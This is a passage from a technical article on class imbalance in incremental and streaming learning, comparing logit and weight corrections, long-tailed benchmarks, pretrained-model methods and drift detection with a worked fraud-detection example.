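Later methods outperformed it. Weight rescaling reached 81.1% accuracy after training on all 1,000 ImageNet classes with the same 20,000 exemplars, and Zhao and colleagues attribute part of the gain to using every exemplar for training.

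The correction also works less well when the memory is small. When Ahn and colleagues cut the ImageNet memory from 20,000 images to 5,000, the correction's average top-1 accuracy fell from 60.5% to 51.3%, while that of separated softmax fell only from 65.2% to 63.5%. With 100 stored images, Huang and colleagues measured 23.4% for the correction and 39.4% for plain replay on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 the correction was ahead by 15.3% to 11.5%.

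### Nearest class mean

The developer can also discard the last layer when making predictions and choose the class with the nearest average features, as iCaRL does with the averages of its exemplars:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_y \lVert \phi(x) - \mu_y \rVert$$

Here φ(x) is the image's features and μ_y is the average of the features for class y. The rule has no class weights that could grow with the number of samples, so it avoids the last layer's bias. It still depends on the features, which the new images have influenced, and on how well a few exemplars represent the class.

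In the experiments of Mittal and colleagues, a network trained with ordinary softmax and distillation averaged 52.7% accuracy when it classified with its last layer and 56.5% when it classified by nearest class mean. Their separated softmax, which also classifies with the last layer, did better than both.

### One fox image, four corrections

Suppose a network uses two features, the imbalance ratio is 20 to 1, and a fox image has the feature values (2, 3). The fox weights are (0.6, 0.8), with length 1, and the wolf weights are (1.6, 1.2), with length 2. These lengths are typical of old and new classes, respectively. The fox logit is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6, and the wolf logit is 1.6 × 2 + 1.2 × 3 = 6.8, so the network predicts wolf.

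| Correction | Fox | Wolf | Prediction | The network predicts fox if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 6.8 | Wolf | |
| Subtract τ log 20, with τ = 1 | 3.6 | 3.8 | Wolf | τ is above 1.07 |
| Weight rescaling, γ = 0.5 | 3.6 | 3.4 | Fox | γ is below 0.53 |
| Two parameters, α = 0.6, β = −1 | 3.6 | 3.1 | Fox | 6.8α + β is below 3.6 |
| Nearest class mean (distances) | 1.0 | 2.0 | Fox | The fox average is the closer one |

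The log-ratio correction narrowly fails here because the network's bias is larger than the counts imply. The two-parameter correction can adapt to this, but only if the bias is also present in the held-out images. With α = 0.7 and β = −1, the wolf score would be 3.8 and the prediction would still be wrong.

The last row assumes average features of (2, 4) for fox and (4, 3) for wolf. If the stored foxes were unusual and averaged (1, 5), the distance to fox would be 2.2 and this method would also predict wolf.

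None of the three score corrections would help if bear, another old class, had a logit of 3.9. Classifying by the nearest class mean could still give the right answer, because it doesn't use the logits.

### What each method needs

| Method | Information or data needed | Work after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced softmax | Class counts in the current training pool | None |
| Logit adjustment with a sliding window | Labels in recent batches | None |
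| Separated softmax | Which classes are new, and exemplars | None |
| Balanced fine-tuning | The end of the step, and equal numbers of samples per class | A few passes over a small set |
| Weight rescaling | Which classes are new | One division |
| Two-parameter correction | Which classes are new, and held-out samples of old and new classes | Fitting two numbers |
| Nearest class mean | Exemplars, or stored averages and a frozen network | Averaging features |

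Of these methods, only the sliding window works unchanged on a stream without clear steps. Weight rescaling is the easiest to try on an existing network because it needs no images.

All these methods are designed for settings where the classes are equally common. A developer who knows the actual class proportions in use can adjust a model trained with balanced softmax by adding the logarithm of each class's proportion to its logit.

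### When no old sample is kept

Without exemplars, every old class has a sample count of zero, so balanced softmax becomes a softmax over the new classes alone. Jodelet and colleagues trained LUCIR this way on 100 ImageNet classes, starting with 50 and adding ten in each of five steps. The network still recognized the old classes but learned almost nothing about the new ones.

One remedy gives each old class a small made-up image count, ε, equal to 0.2% of the images in a new class, which is 2.6 images on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-100.

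| Loss | Accuracy on the first 50 classes | Accuracy on the later 50 | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 29.8% | 47.0% | 38.4% |
| Balanced softmax, old count 0 | 79.4% | 4.6% | 42.0% |
| Balanced softmax, old count 2.6 | About 75% | About 35% | About 55% |

How to choose ε in advance is an open question. Jodelet and colleagues found that the best value after one added step was not the best at the end of training.

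Classifying by nearest class mean also works without stored images if the developer freezes the features after the first step. The means then stay valid, and the developer stores only one list of numbers per class. On CIFAR-100 with 50 starting classes, this method averaged 59.8% over the steps, about the same as LUCIR with the made-up count (59.4%). The first step must be large enough to teach features that also suit later classes.

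Another option is to fit the correction on different data. Slim, Belouadah and colleagues (2021), in *Dataset Knowledge Transfer for Class-Incremental Learning without Memory*, built ten reference data sets of 100 ImageNet classes each and trained a network on each in steps, without replay. They could keep the reference images, so they fitted the correction on held-out images of every class. They then averaged the fitted parameters over the ten data sets and applied them to a network trained on the target data.

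They also fitted a separate α and β for the classes of each earlier step, because the bias differs among old classes too. This requires storing 108 numbers for ten steps. The table shows LUCIR's average accuracy with ten steps, excluding the first.

| Target data | No correction | One transferred pair for the newest classes | A transferred pair for every step | All data at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
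| 100 other ImageNet classes | 30.1% | 36.8% | 46.1% | 75.5% |
| 100 bird classes | 31.4% | 37.7% | 45.4% | 80.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 33.7% | 37.1% | 42.2% | 72.7% |
| 100 food classes | 26.4% | 31.5% | 37.1% | 71.0% |

The gains are largest when the target data most resemble the reference data. On the food images, which do not come from ImageNet, a single reference data set already gave 36.7%.

The correction does much less for some other methods. Learning without Forgetting gained only about two points in the same tests, though its 46.4% on CIFAR-100 still beat corrected LUCIR. Each target dataset had 100 classes, with 500 training images per class, split into the same number of equal steps as the reference datasets. When Slim and colleagues halved the target's images, both methods still gained, though usually less. Developers whose steps vary in size have less reason to expect the parameters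 to carry over.

### What old-class recall costs

Zhao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-100 network without distillation. Before any correction, its recall was 33% on the 80 old classes and 84% on the 20 new ones. Lowering the logits of the new classes returns some old-class images to their correct class, but it also moves some new-class images into old classes.

Jodelet and colleagues measured this trade-off by multiplying the old classes' counts in balanced softmax by a factor, which they also call α. A smaller factor protects old classes more. The results are for CIFAR-100 with 50 starting classes, five steps of ten classes each and 20 exemplars per class. The accuracy on the later classes is calculated from the other two columns, since each group has 50 classes.

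| Factor on old counts | First 50 classes | Later 50 classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.1% | 57.0% | 54.6% |
| 0.5 | 58.8% | 52.1% | 55.4% |
| 0.25 | 64.0% | 45.8% | 54.9% |
| 0.1 | 68.4% | 34.7% | 51.5% |

Halving the counts raises recall on the first classes by 6.7 points and lowers it on the later ones by 4.9. Going from 0.5 to 0.1 raises recall on the first classes by another 9.6 points and lowers it on the later ones by another 17.4. Overall accuracy hardly changes over the first three rows, so the choice between them depends on which classes are worse to miss.

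The factor can also be learned during training, on a small balanced set held out from the stored samples. This gave 61.2% on the first classes and 55.2% overall. However, it requires computing gradients through the training updates, which takes much more memory.

### Comparing gains after the same correction

A change in training can improve how the network ranks the old classes without raising its accuracy, because new classes still get the highest score. Zhao and colleagues found this with distillation in their five-step CIFAR-100 experiment.

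| Training | Final accuracy as trained | After weight rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 43.3% | 50.8% |
| Cross-entropy and distillation | 42.9% | 59.2% |
| Effect of distillation | −0.4 points | +8.4 points |

A developer who compared the uncorrected networks would have dropped distillation as useless. Among the 8,000 test images from old classes, distillation cut confusions between old classes from 1,333 to 1,012 but raised the number misclassified as new classes from 4,027 to 4,314. The distillation loss covers only the old logits, so it doesn't penalise a high score for a new class.

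Conversely, a method can look better only because it is less biased. Ahn and colleagues compared ordinary distillation with a version that computes a separate softmax for each earlier step to avoid copying the old network's preference for recent classes. On ImageNet, the second version led by 2.1 points without a correction, by 1.2 after balanced fine-tuning and by 0.8 with separated softmax. ER-ACE's lead over plain replay shrank even more when Deng and colleagues fitted an offset to both methods.

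A fair comparison applies the same correction procedure to every network but fits the correction's parameters separately for each one. Two networks trained on the same class counts can have different biases, so an offset that suits one may overcorrect or undercorrect the other.

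## Classes that are rare from the start

In most of the experiments so far, every class had plenty of images when the network first learned it, and became a minority only because the developer discarded most of them. Other classes have few images from the start. If a shop has five photos of truffles when they first go on sale, the memory can keep all five in later seasons. Recall on truffles may still be low, because five photos teach the network little about what truffles look like.

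Correcting the last layer helps only if the features can separate the classes, and these features may never have separated truffles from mushrooms. Forgetting measures don't show the problem, because recall was low from the start.

### Ordered and shuffled benchmarks

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Tailed Class Incremental Learning*, built the benchmarks that most later work uses. They removed training images so that class sizes fall exponentially and the least frequent class has one hundredth as many images as the most frequent. On CIFAR-100, if i runs from 0 for the largest class to 99 for the smallest, class i keeps about

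$$n_i = 500 \times 0.01^{\,i/99}$$

images. The largest class has 500, a middle one about 50 and the smallest five. With the usual 20 exemplars per class, the 30 smallest classes never lose an image.

The ordered benchmark introduces the classes by size, largest first. The shuffled benchmark introduces them in random order, so frequent and rare classes arrive together. Both use a balanced test set. The network usually learns 50 classes first and the rest in five or ten later steps.

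In the ordered benchmark, with ten classes per later step, the classes that arrive together differ in size by only about 1.5 to 1, while in the shuffled benchmark they can differ by almost 100 to 1. The ordered benchmark also reverses the usual imbalance between old and new classes. In the last three of its five later steps, the new classes have 5 to 19 images each, while most old classes have 20 exemplars. In those steps, a correction that always lowers the scores of new classes would hurt the classes that have less data.

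Liu and colleagues trained a network on all 100 classes at once, and its accuracy was 68.64% on the full CIFAR-100 and 36.94% on the thinned version. Forgetting didn't cause this drop of almost 32 points, because the network learned all the classes together. Unequal class sizes don't explain all of it, since the thinned set is also smaller overall, with about 10,900 of the original 50,000 images.

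The ranking of methods also changed. LUCIR with nearest-class-mean classification did best on the thinned CIFAR-100, but PODNet, which penalises changes in features at several layers, did best on 100 thinned ImageNet classes. DER, which adds features at each step, averaged 29.5% on the shuffled CIFAR-100 benchmark, compared with 34.6% for LUCIR.

### Two-stage training with learnable weight scaling

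Liu and colleagues proposed a remedy that can be added to an existing method. Each step has two stages:

1. Train the whole network with the method's usual loss, on batches drawn at random from the new images and the exemplars.
2. Freeze the features and the old classes' last-layer weights. Then draw batches in which every class is equally likely, and train the new classes' weights together with one multiplier per class.

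At prediction time, the network multiplies each class's logit by that class's multiplier. The developer discards the multipliers before the next step. The method resembles the weight rescaling of Zhao and colleagues, except that every class gets its own fitted factor. It can therefore scale up the logit of a rare new class while scaling down the logit of a frequent one from the same step.

The table gives average incremental accuracy without and with the second stage, for 50 starting classes and five later steps.

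| Method | CIFAR-100, ordered | CIFAR-100, shuffled | 100 ImageNet classes, ordered | 100 ImageNet classes, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEIL | 38.5% → 39.0% | 31.9% → 34.2% | 50.7% → 51.4% | 42.9% → 49.3% |
| LUCIR | 42.7% → 45.9% | 35.1% → 39.4% | 52.9% → 54.2% | 45.8% → 52.1% |
| PODNet | 44.1% → 44.4% | 34.6% → 36.4% | 58.8% → 58.8% | 49.7% → 51.6% |

Some of these averages exceed 36.94%, the accuracy from training on all the data at once, because they include early steps with fewer classes. The second stage helped most on the shuffled benchmark, where class sizes within a step differ most. The largest gain was 6.4 points, for EEIL on ImageNet.

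The second stage helped only if it froze the old weights or added the multipliers. On the balanced CIFAR-100 benchmark with ten later steps, LUCIR averaged 58.7% without a second stage. Adding one that retrained the whole last layer without multipliers cut this to 26.3%. Liu and colleagues explain that the altered weights carry over into the next step and distort the features. Freezing the old weights or adding the multipliers brought the average to about 60%, and doing both brought it to 60.6%.

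Liu and colleagues report results for the rare classes only in a graph of the ordered CIFAR-100 benchmark, without numbers. In the graph, EEIL and LUCIR gain substantially on the rare classes and lose less on the frequent ones, while PODNet gains little.

### Gradient reweighting

A separate second stage takes time, 30 extra passes through the data in this case. He and Zhu instead correct the imbalance during ordinary training. Frequent classes produce larger gradients for their last-layer weights, so their weights move further. The method keeps a running total Φ of the gradient lengths for each class j and multiplies each new gradient by

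$$\alpha_j = \frac{\min_m \Phi_m}{\Phi_j}$$

If the total is 40 for apples and 5 for truffles, and truffles have the lowest total of any class, the apple gradient shrinks to one eighth of its size and the truffle gradient stays the same. The scaling factor changes during training because it depends on how far the weights have been pushed rather than on the number of images.

Slowing down the frequent classes makes their logits lag, which raises the loss on their images and makes their gradients grow again. He and Zhu counter this by adding the logarithm of each class's share of the training images to its logit in the loss, as balanced softmax does.

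From the second step on, the method computes α separately for old and new classes and then balances the two groups. According to the paper, an extra factor favours new classes because they have had no earlier training. As printed, however, the factor is below 1 and multiplies the new classes' gradients, so it would weaken those gradients.

The comparison used the thinned data sets in shuffled order, learned from scratch in ten equal steps. The table gives average incremental accuracy.

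| Method | CIFAR-100 | 100 ImageNet classes | 101 food classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight rescaling | 27.6% | 32.6% | 16.6% |
| EEIL with the second stage | 33.6% | 36.8% | 19.8% |
| LUCIR with the second stage | 31.1% | 39.9% | 27.7% |
| Gradient reweighting | 35.7% | 45.1% | 29.1% |

The advantage disappeared on CIFAR-100 when the network learned half the classes first. With five later steps, gradient reweighting averaged 40.2% and FOSTER with the second stage averaged 40.3%.

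Weight rescaling does badly here. He and Zhu plotted the lengths of the weight vectors and found that rescaling and the two-parameter correction evened out the lengths between steps but left large differences within each step, because both methods give every new class the same correction. The paper's accuracy figures are averages over all classes, so they don't show how much the rare classes gained.

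### Frequent classes lose more data

The same memory limit discards more images from large classes than from small ones. On the thinned CIFAR-100, the largest class loses 480 images and the 30 smallest lose none. He and Zhu argue that the model can therefore be expected to forget more about frequent classes.

He and Zhu followed two ImageNet classes from the first step, one with 1,017 training images and one with 33. Under LUCIR with the second stage, accuracy fell further on the larger class. They note that Kim and colleagues had reported a different pattern.

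Results from two classes are weak evidence that frequency affects forgetting, because Tamajo et al. and Xu et al. found that forgetting varies widely even among classes with equal numbers of exemplars. The rare class may also have started with lower accuracy and so had fewer points to lose.

He and Zhu used the idea to change the distillation penalty. Let s_j be the number of images class j has lost, z_j its new logit and ẑ_j the previous network's logit. Part of their penalty replaces z_j with

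$$\tilde z_j = \frac{s_j}{\sum_m s_m}\,z_j + \left(1-\frac{s_j}{\sum_m s_m}\right)\hat z_j$$

For a class that lost nothing, this is the old logit, so changing the class's logit adds nothing to this part of the penalty. A class that lost many images keeps more of the difference between the logits, so the penalty restricts changes to its logit more strongly. When He and Zhu tested the change with their simpler form of gradient reweighting, it raised average accuracy by 0.3 to 1.5 points over ordinary distillation.

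### Weaker distillation when classes are unequal

Sakai and Hotta (2026), in *Dynamic Distillation and Gradient Consistency for Robust Long-Tailed Incremental Learning*, take almost the opposite view. They argue that distillation preserves mostly the frequent classes and crowds out learning of the rare ones, so it should weaken as the class sizes become more unequal. They measure inequality by normalised entropy,

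$$H = -\frac{\sum_k p_k\log p_k}{\log K}$$

where p_k is the share of class k among all the images so far and K is the number of classes. H is 1 if all classes are equally large and approaches 0 if one class has nearly all the images. The weight on distillation is H times a term that rises from 0.50 to 0.73 during each step.

They added this weighting and a second change, described below, to gradient reweighting. On the thinned CIFAR-100 in ten steps, final accuracy rose from 30.0% to 35.0% in the ordered benchmark and from 29.7% to 33.5% in the shuffled one. Training took 1.3% longer.

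The entropy probably doesn't explain much of this gain. For all 100 classes of the thinned CIFAR-100, H is about 0.87, so even a ratio of 100 to 1 weakens distillation by only 13%. After the first ordered step, when the classes are similar in size, H is almost 1. Yet adding H to the rising term raised ordered accuracy from 30.1% to 33.6%. He and Zhu found that halving the strength of their own distillation changed average accuracy on CIFAR-100 by only 0.1 points, though in a different set-up. Sakai and Hotta's tables don't show how much results vary between runs, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

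The second change is meant to smooth training by discouraging sudden changes in the gradient g relative to its running average ḡ. The printed rule is

$$g' = g + 0.1\,(g-\bar g)$$

This makes each deviation from the average 10% larger. Damping it would require a minus sign, so either the formula or the description is wrong.

This second change raised accuracy on the rarest group of CIFAR-100 classes by about three points over gradient reweighting, without reducing accuracy on classes with more than 100 images. Sakai and Hotta don't report a separate rare-class result for the entropy weighting.

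### When pretrained features help

If a rare class has weak features because it has few images, a network pretrained on a much larger collection may do better. *A Simple Efficiency Incremental Learning Framework via Vision-Language Model with Nonlinear Multi-Adapters* (2026) tested an incremental method built on CLIP. Its accuracy fell by at most about seven points when the smallest class was reduced from the size of the largest class to one hundredth of that size. Liu and colleagues saw a drop of almost 32 points when they trained from scratch, though the set-ups differ.

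The benefit of fine-tuning a pretrained network depends on the data. *SciLT* (2026) compared this approach with training from scratch, without incremental steps. On long-tailed versions of ImageNet and Places365 (scene photographs), fine-tuning helped rare classes more than frequent ones. On iNaturalist (photographs of plant and animal species), it brought only marginal gains overall and slightly lowered accuracy on frequent classes.

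Fine-tuning on unequal classes can also bias a pretrained network. APART, the method in *Adaptive Adapter Routing for Long-Tailed Class-Incremental Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), freezes the pretrained network and trains only adapters, small extra layers inserted into each of its blocks. It adds a second set of adapters mainly for rare classes, since leaving out the most frequent classes reduces the imbalance. For example, if three classes have 500, 50 and 5 images, leaving out the first reduces the largest ratio from 100:1 to 10:1. A fixed cut-off between rare and frequent classes would be arbitrary, so APART learns how strongly each image should train the second set. It stores no exemplars.

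### Nearest class mean against more elaborate classifiers

Some methods leave the pretrained network frozen and calculate the last layer directly. Let Z hold the features of all training images and Y their labels, written as a one for the true class and zeros elsewhere. Ridge regression, which predicts Y from Z while keeping the weights small, has the solution

$$W = (G+\tau I)^{-1}Z^{\top}Y,\qquad G = Z^{\top}Z$$

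where τ sets the penalty on large weights and I is the identity matrix. Both G and ZᵀY are sums over images. A developer can add each step's contribution, delete the images, and end up with the same W as if all the data had been available at once. These classifiers therefore don't forget, and any weakness on rare classes has another cause.

Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Aware Analytic Class-Incremental Learning for Long-Tailed Distributions*, found a large weakness when most classes have few training images. They kept all the training images for 30% of the classes, cut the others to five each, and divided the classes at random over ten steps. GACL is plain ridge regression on an expanded set of features, and RanPAC is a close relative. AIR also weights each class by the inverse of its size, and AnaCP adds a calculation that pushes the classes apart. The table gives final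 accuracy with two pretrained networks, DINOv2 and MoCo-v3.

| Classifier | CIFAR-100, DINOv2 | ImageNet-R, DINOv2 | CUB birds, DINOv2 | CIFAR-100, MoCo-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest class mean | 80.4% | 66.2% | 82.1% | 55.3% |
| GACL | 48.8% | 47.8% | 80.8% | 30.8% |
| RanPAC | 49.3% | 48.3% | 81.1% | 31.2% |
| AIR | 64.9% | 54.5% | 80.7% | 65.1% |
| AnaCP | 72.9% | 67.2% | 83.6% | 57.4% |

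On CIFAR-100 with DINOv2, the nearest class mean beat every more elaborate method, with an overall accuracy of 80.4%. Tran and colleagues don't report its recall on the 70 rare classes, but it must be at least 72%. The method would need that much to reach 80.4% even if it classified every test image of the 30 frequent classes correctly.

Tran and colleagues explain the result through the eigenvalues of G, which measure how much the training features vary in each direction. Five images can vary in at most four directions around their average, so the directions that matter for rare classes have eigenvalues near zero. Ridge regression divides by the eigenvalue plus τ. A small τ therefore magnifies noise in those directions, and a τ large enough to prevent this can also weaken what the classifier learns about the frequent classes. The nearest class mean classifier needs only the average of each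 class, which five images can estimate fairly well. FeCAM, which estimates how features vary within each class separately, reached only 33.4% on CIFAR-100 with DINOv2, as expected from this explanation.

Bias toward frequent classes probably plays a large part too. Regression on ones and zeros estimates class probabilities, so its predictions depend on class frequencies, much as softmax predictions do. Weighting classes by inverse size, as AIR does, added 16 points to GACL with DINOv2 and 34 with MoCo-v3. With MoCo-v3, AIR also beat the nearest class mean by ten points. Classifying by nearest class mean evidently needs features that already group images of the same class closely.

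The remedy that Tran and colleagues propose creates extra features for rare classes. It mixes the features of two images from the same class, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats this until the class has up to 200 real and artificial samples. Added to GACL with DINOv2, it had these effects:

| Data | Frequent classes | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 95.4% → 95.3% | 12.5% → 38.0% |
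| ImageNet-R | 83.4% → 89.0% | 21.1% → 47.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 95.0% → 94.0% | 13.3% → 52.7% |

The two groups probably leave out some classes, since no single split between them produces the overall accuracy both before and after the change.

Borrowing variation from frequent classes worked even better for GACL. On ImageNet-R, it raised rare-class accuracy to 64.1%, compared with 49.7% for mixing within the class in the same test, but lowered accuracy on the frequent classes by about two points. For AnaCP, mixing within the class was at least as good in most cases.

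AnaCP with mixing had the best result on CIFAR-100 with DINOv2, 82.7%, about two points above the nearest-class-mean classifier. But this version also adjusts the scores by class size, and Tran and colleagues tuned its settings on 20% of every class's images, which they set aside before thinning the data. The other methods kept their default settings. A developer with only five photos of a rare class would have no such extra images for tuning.

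### Descriptions in place of missing images

CLIP can classify an image without training on the developer's data by comparing the image with phrases such as "a photo of a truffle". This is a useful baseline because unequal class sizes in that data can't affect it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Compensating Visual Insufficiency with Stratified Language Guidance for Long-Tail Class Incremental Learning* that fine-tuning CLIP on long-tailed data can make it perform worse than before.

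Their method gives rare classes more text to make up for the missing images. For each step, a language model writes:

1. a sentence on what the step's classes have in common;
2. the most distinctive visual features of each class;
3. for each rare class that CLIP's text features place close to others, the features that set it apart from them.

The program repeats the third task until only one similar class remains, then requests a direct comparison of the two classes, with a limit on the number of rounds. The network classifies an image by comparing it with all these descriptions and taking a weighted sum of the matches. Training pushes the weights for rare classes toward the more detailed descriptions. The method stores the average and spread of each class's features instead of old images, and generates artificial features from these statistics.

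The table gives final accuracy after ten steps. The largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest on ImageNet-R and CIFAR-100, and ten times on CUB. DAP is another method for long-tailed incremental learning with a pretrained network.

| Method | ImageNet-R | CIFAR-100 | CUB birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without training | 68.2% | 62.1% | 45.6% |
| DAP | 64.8% | 60.2% | 42.4% |
| APART | 65.2% | 60.9% | 43.5% |
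| Language descriptions | 72.1% | 64.0% | 51.5% |

Both earlier methods did worse than CLIP did with no further training. The descriptions added two to six points to that baseline, so most of the accuracy came from the pretrained model.

In a test on ImageNet-R without incremental steps, CLIP's accuracy on rare classes (those with fewer than 100 images) was 66.7% without further training, 62.4% after training an adapter, and 71.5% after training with the descriptions. In the ten-step version, Wang and colleagues report that their method beat the previous best by 7.2 points on rare classes.

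They also report that the adaptive weighting raised accuracy by an average of 16.6 points on rare classes and 4.1 on frequent ones. These gains are hard to reconcile with their test of each component, in which the weighting and its constraints raised overall accuracy from 69.4% to 72.1%, a gain of 2.7 points that is smaller than either group's.

Descriptions can mislead if they mention things a camera can't see. Wang and colleagues give the example of candles, which the language model described as having "various colors and scents", text that CLIP has trouble interpreting. The method also needs class names that both models have learned. For example, a language model can't describe a shop's new own-brand biscuit from its name alone.

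## Classes that disappear and come back

In the benchmarks so far, each class arrives in one training step and afterwards appears only as exemplars. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) points out that this setting assumes a class never returns in new data. Many real data sources don't follow that pattern. A data stream delivers samples one at a time or in small batches, without marked steps, and its classes can become rare, disappear and return.

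*Online Ensemble Learning of Data Streams with Gradually Evolved Classes* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2016) calls this class evolution and defines three events. Let C_t be the set of classes with a positive probability of occurring at time t.

- A class emerges at time t if it is in C_t and was in no earlier set.
- It disappears at time t if it is in C_{t−1} but not in C_t.
- It reoccurs at time t if it was in some earlier set, was missing just before t, and is in C_t again.

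In tweets posted mainly between 2008 and 2011, "job" and "music" were topics throughout, "royal wedding" emerged, and "Christmas" vanished and came back. Earlier methods assumed that a class appears or disappears all at once, but topics usually grow and fade gradually. An emerging class therefore starts as a minority even if it later dominates the stream.

### A change in frequency or in appearance

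Concept drift is any change over time in the joint distribution of samples and classes, p(x, y). This distribution is the product of the class's share, P(y), and the distribution of samples within the class, p(x | y), so drift can come from a change in either one. Wang, Minku and Yao (2017), in *A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift*, also list a third kind of drift, a change in P(y | x), the probability of each class for a given sample.

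All three changes can occur in card fraud. The share of fraudulent payments may double before Christmas, which changes P(y). Thieves may switch from buying electronics to buying gift cards, which changes p(x | y). The bank may start to count as fraud a practice it used to tolerate, which changes P(y | x) for payments that look the same as before.

The three kinds are less distinct than the list suggests. Wang, Minku and Yao describe a change in P(y) without a change in P(y | x), which is possible only if the classes don't overlap. In the earlier example with two overlapping normal distributions, changing only the class ratio moved the best boundary by up to two standard deviations.

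Adding a constant to the logits can correct for a change in a class's frequency, but a class that looks different when it returns requires new samples.

### A fraud pattern that returns altered

Suppose a bank handles 10,000 payments a day. For 50 days in spring, 20 payments a day are one kind of fraud, 1,000 in total. This fraud then disappears for six months and returns in autumn at the same rate.

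Each payment has one measurement of how much the card's recent activity looks like a thief testing a stolen number, and another of how large the payment is for that customer. Ordinary payments average (0, 0) and the spring frauds average (2, 2). In autumn, the thieves still test the cards but keep the amounts normal, so the frauds average (2, 0). Each measurement has a standard deviation of 1 in every group.

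For simplicity, the detector assigns each payment to the nearer class average. In spring it has 92% recall and raises false alarms on 8% of ordinary payments. That false alarm rate is far too high for a real bank, and it is high because the rule ignores how rare fraud is. Without retraining, the detector has 50% recall on the autumn frauds.

### Forgetting through a sliding window

A common way to follow a changing stream is to train only on the most recent samples. With a window of 100,000 payments, the detector trains on the last ten days. Ten days after the last spring fraud, the window contains no fraud, so a detector trained on it has no fraud class to predict. Its recall on the first autumn frauds is 0%, compared with 50% for the spring detector without updates.

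Sun and colleagues object that a sliding window also discards useful samples of classes that haven't changed. However, *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) describes deliberately forgetting an absent class as a way to save memory.

For a window-based detector, recall after the class returns measures how fast the detector relearns the class, not how much it remembered. Averaging recall over the whole period hides poor recall after the return. If the detector catches 92% of the 1,000 spring frauds and none of the first 100 autumn frauds, its overall recall is still 84%.

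Even a running estimate of recall can mislead, because it changes only when a member of the class arrives. During the six months without fraud, the bank's display would keep showing the last value from spring. A more useful report gives recall on the first 10, 100 and 1,000 samples after the class returns.

### Tracking how common each class is

Wang, Minku and Yao estimate the current share of class k with a running average that gives old samples less and less weight:

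$$w_k^{(t)} = \theta\, w_k^{(t-1)} + (1-\theta)\,\mathbb{1}[y_t = k]$$

Here θ is a decay factor between 0 and 1, and the last term is 1 if the new sample belongs to class k and 0 otherwise. Wang, Minku and Yao, in *Resampling-Based Ensemble Methods for Online Class Imbalance Learning*, use the estimate to control online bagging, which trains several models at once and shows each model every sample a random number of times. The OOB version raises that number for the minority class, and the UOB version lowers it for the majority class. If the classes swap roles, both versions adjust the resampling to match.

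The decay factor is hard to set for very rare classes. With θ = 0.9, the estimate jumps to at least 10% whenever a fraud arrives and falls below 0.1% within about 45 payments, although the true share is 0.2% throughout. With θ = 0.9999, the estimate averages over roughly a day of payments. But when the frauds return in autumn, it starts from zero, and the first fraud raises it to 0.01%. A rule that balances the classes by this estimate would count that fraud about 10,000 times, so the detector would learn the details of a single payment.

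Resampling also cannot help while the class is absent, because there are no examples of it to resample. It speeds up learning once labelled frauds arrive, but it does not preserve what the model learned about fraud in spring.

The estimate can instead correct predictions. *Inference-Time Prior Adaptation for Imbalanced Data Streams under Concept Drift* (Callies, Ntoutsi and Zimek, 2026) describes PAI-KNN, which keeps a plain window of 1,024 samples and finds the 20 nearest to the new one. At the setting that most favours rare classes, it divides each class's count among these neighbours by the class's count in recent data and predicts the class with the highest result. If 3 of the 20 neighbours are frauds, and the recent data contain 24 frauds and 1,000 ordinary payments, fraud scores 3/24 = 0.125 and ordinary scores 17/1,000 = 0.017, so the method predicts fraud.

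PAI-KNN decides how far back "recent" goes by comparing the class shares in windows of 64 to 1,024 samples and using the longest window that shows no statistically significant change. On artificial streams whose class ratio changed, it matched leading ensembles on the geometric mean of the recalls but had lower accuracy. It generally did worse than its competitors on streams that didn't change, where accumulating data helps.

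PAI-KNN would fail on the autumn frauds. At 20 frauds a day, a window of 1,024 payments holds about two frauds. After a long absence it holds none, so the fraud count among the neighbours is zero whatever the correction.

### Alarms triggered by falling recall

Another approach is to detect when the model no longer fits and then replace it. An older method, DDM, raises an alarm when the overall error rate rises. Wang, Minku and colleagues, in *Concept Drift Detection for Online Class Imbalance Learning* (2013), showed why this works badly with a rare class. In one of their artificial streams, overall accuracy fell further when only the class proportions changed than when the minority class itself changed. Minority-class recall dropped clearly and consistently only when the class itself changed.

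Their method, DDM-OCI, therefore monitors minority-class recall, using a running average p with a decay factor of 0.9. It computes the standard deviation as s = √(p(1 − p)/i), where i is the number of samples, and remembers the values p_max and s_max from the moment when p + s was highest. It then applies two thresholds:

1. If p − s falls to p_max − 2s_max or below, the method issues a warning and starts storing new samples.
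2. If p − s falls to p_max − 3s_max or below, it discards the model and trains a new one on the samples stored since the warning.

The formula for s makes the method oversensitive. Suppose recall is 80% after 100 samples, so that s is 4 points and the alarm threshold is 68%. One missed sample lowers the running average to 72%, and subtracting the new s of 4.5 points gives 67.5%, which triggers the alarm. The formula treats p as an average of 100 samples, but with a decay factor of 0.9, p fluctuates as much as an average of about 19 samples, for which s would be 9 points.

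The results fit this calculation. In tests on twelve streams, each with 1,000 samples and one true change, DDM-OCI raised between one and six alarms per stream on average, and DDM between zero and two. DDM-OCI usually responded to the change sooner, but in one stream a false alarm shortly before the change delayed the true detection.

Replacing the model can also hurt when the alarm is right. In a test on faults in a motion sensor, DDM-OCI detected the change promptly, but recall recovered more slowly than it did in a model without an alarm. The old model probably adapted to the new faults more easily than a new model could learn them from scratch.

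The bank would have the same problem. The alarm cannot go off while there are no frauds, and in autumn it goes off only after the detector has missed some. The reset then discards what the detector had learned about card testing, even though it still applies, and leaves it only the few frauds since the warning to learn from.

The method also needs labels. *Learning Unbiased Cluster Descriptors for Interpretable Imbalanced Concept Drift Detection* (2026) tries to detect such changes without labels, on data whose largest cluster is 15 times the size of its smallest. In the bank's stream, ordinary payments outnumber frauds by about 500 to 1.

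### Keeping old minority samples

Because rare samples are few, a developer can store them all. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2007), in *A general framework for mining concept-drifting data streams with skewed distributions*, combined this with undersampling of the majority class. In her own summary, Gao, in *Ensemble Approaches for Classifying Concept-Drifting Data Streams*, describes the procedure:

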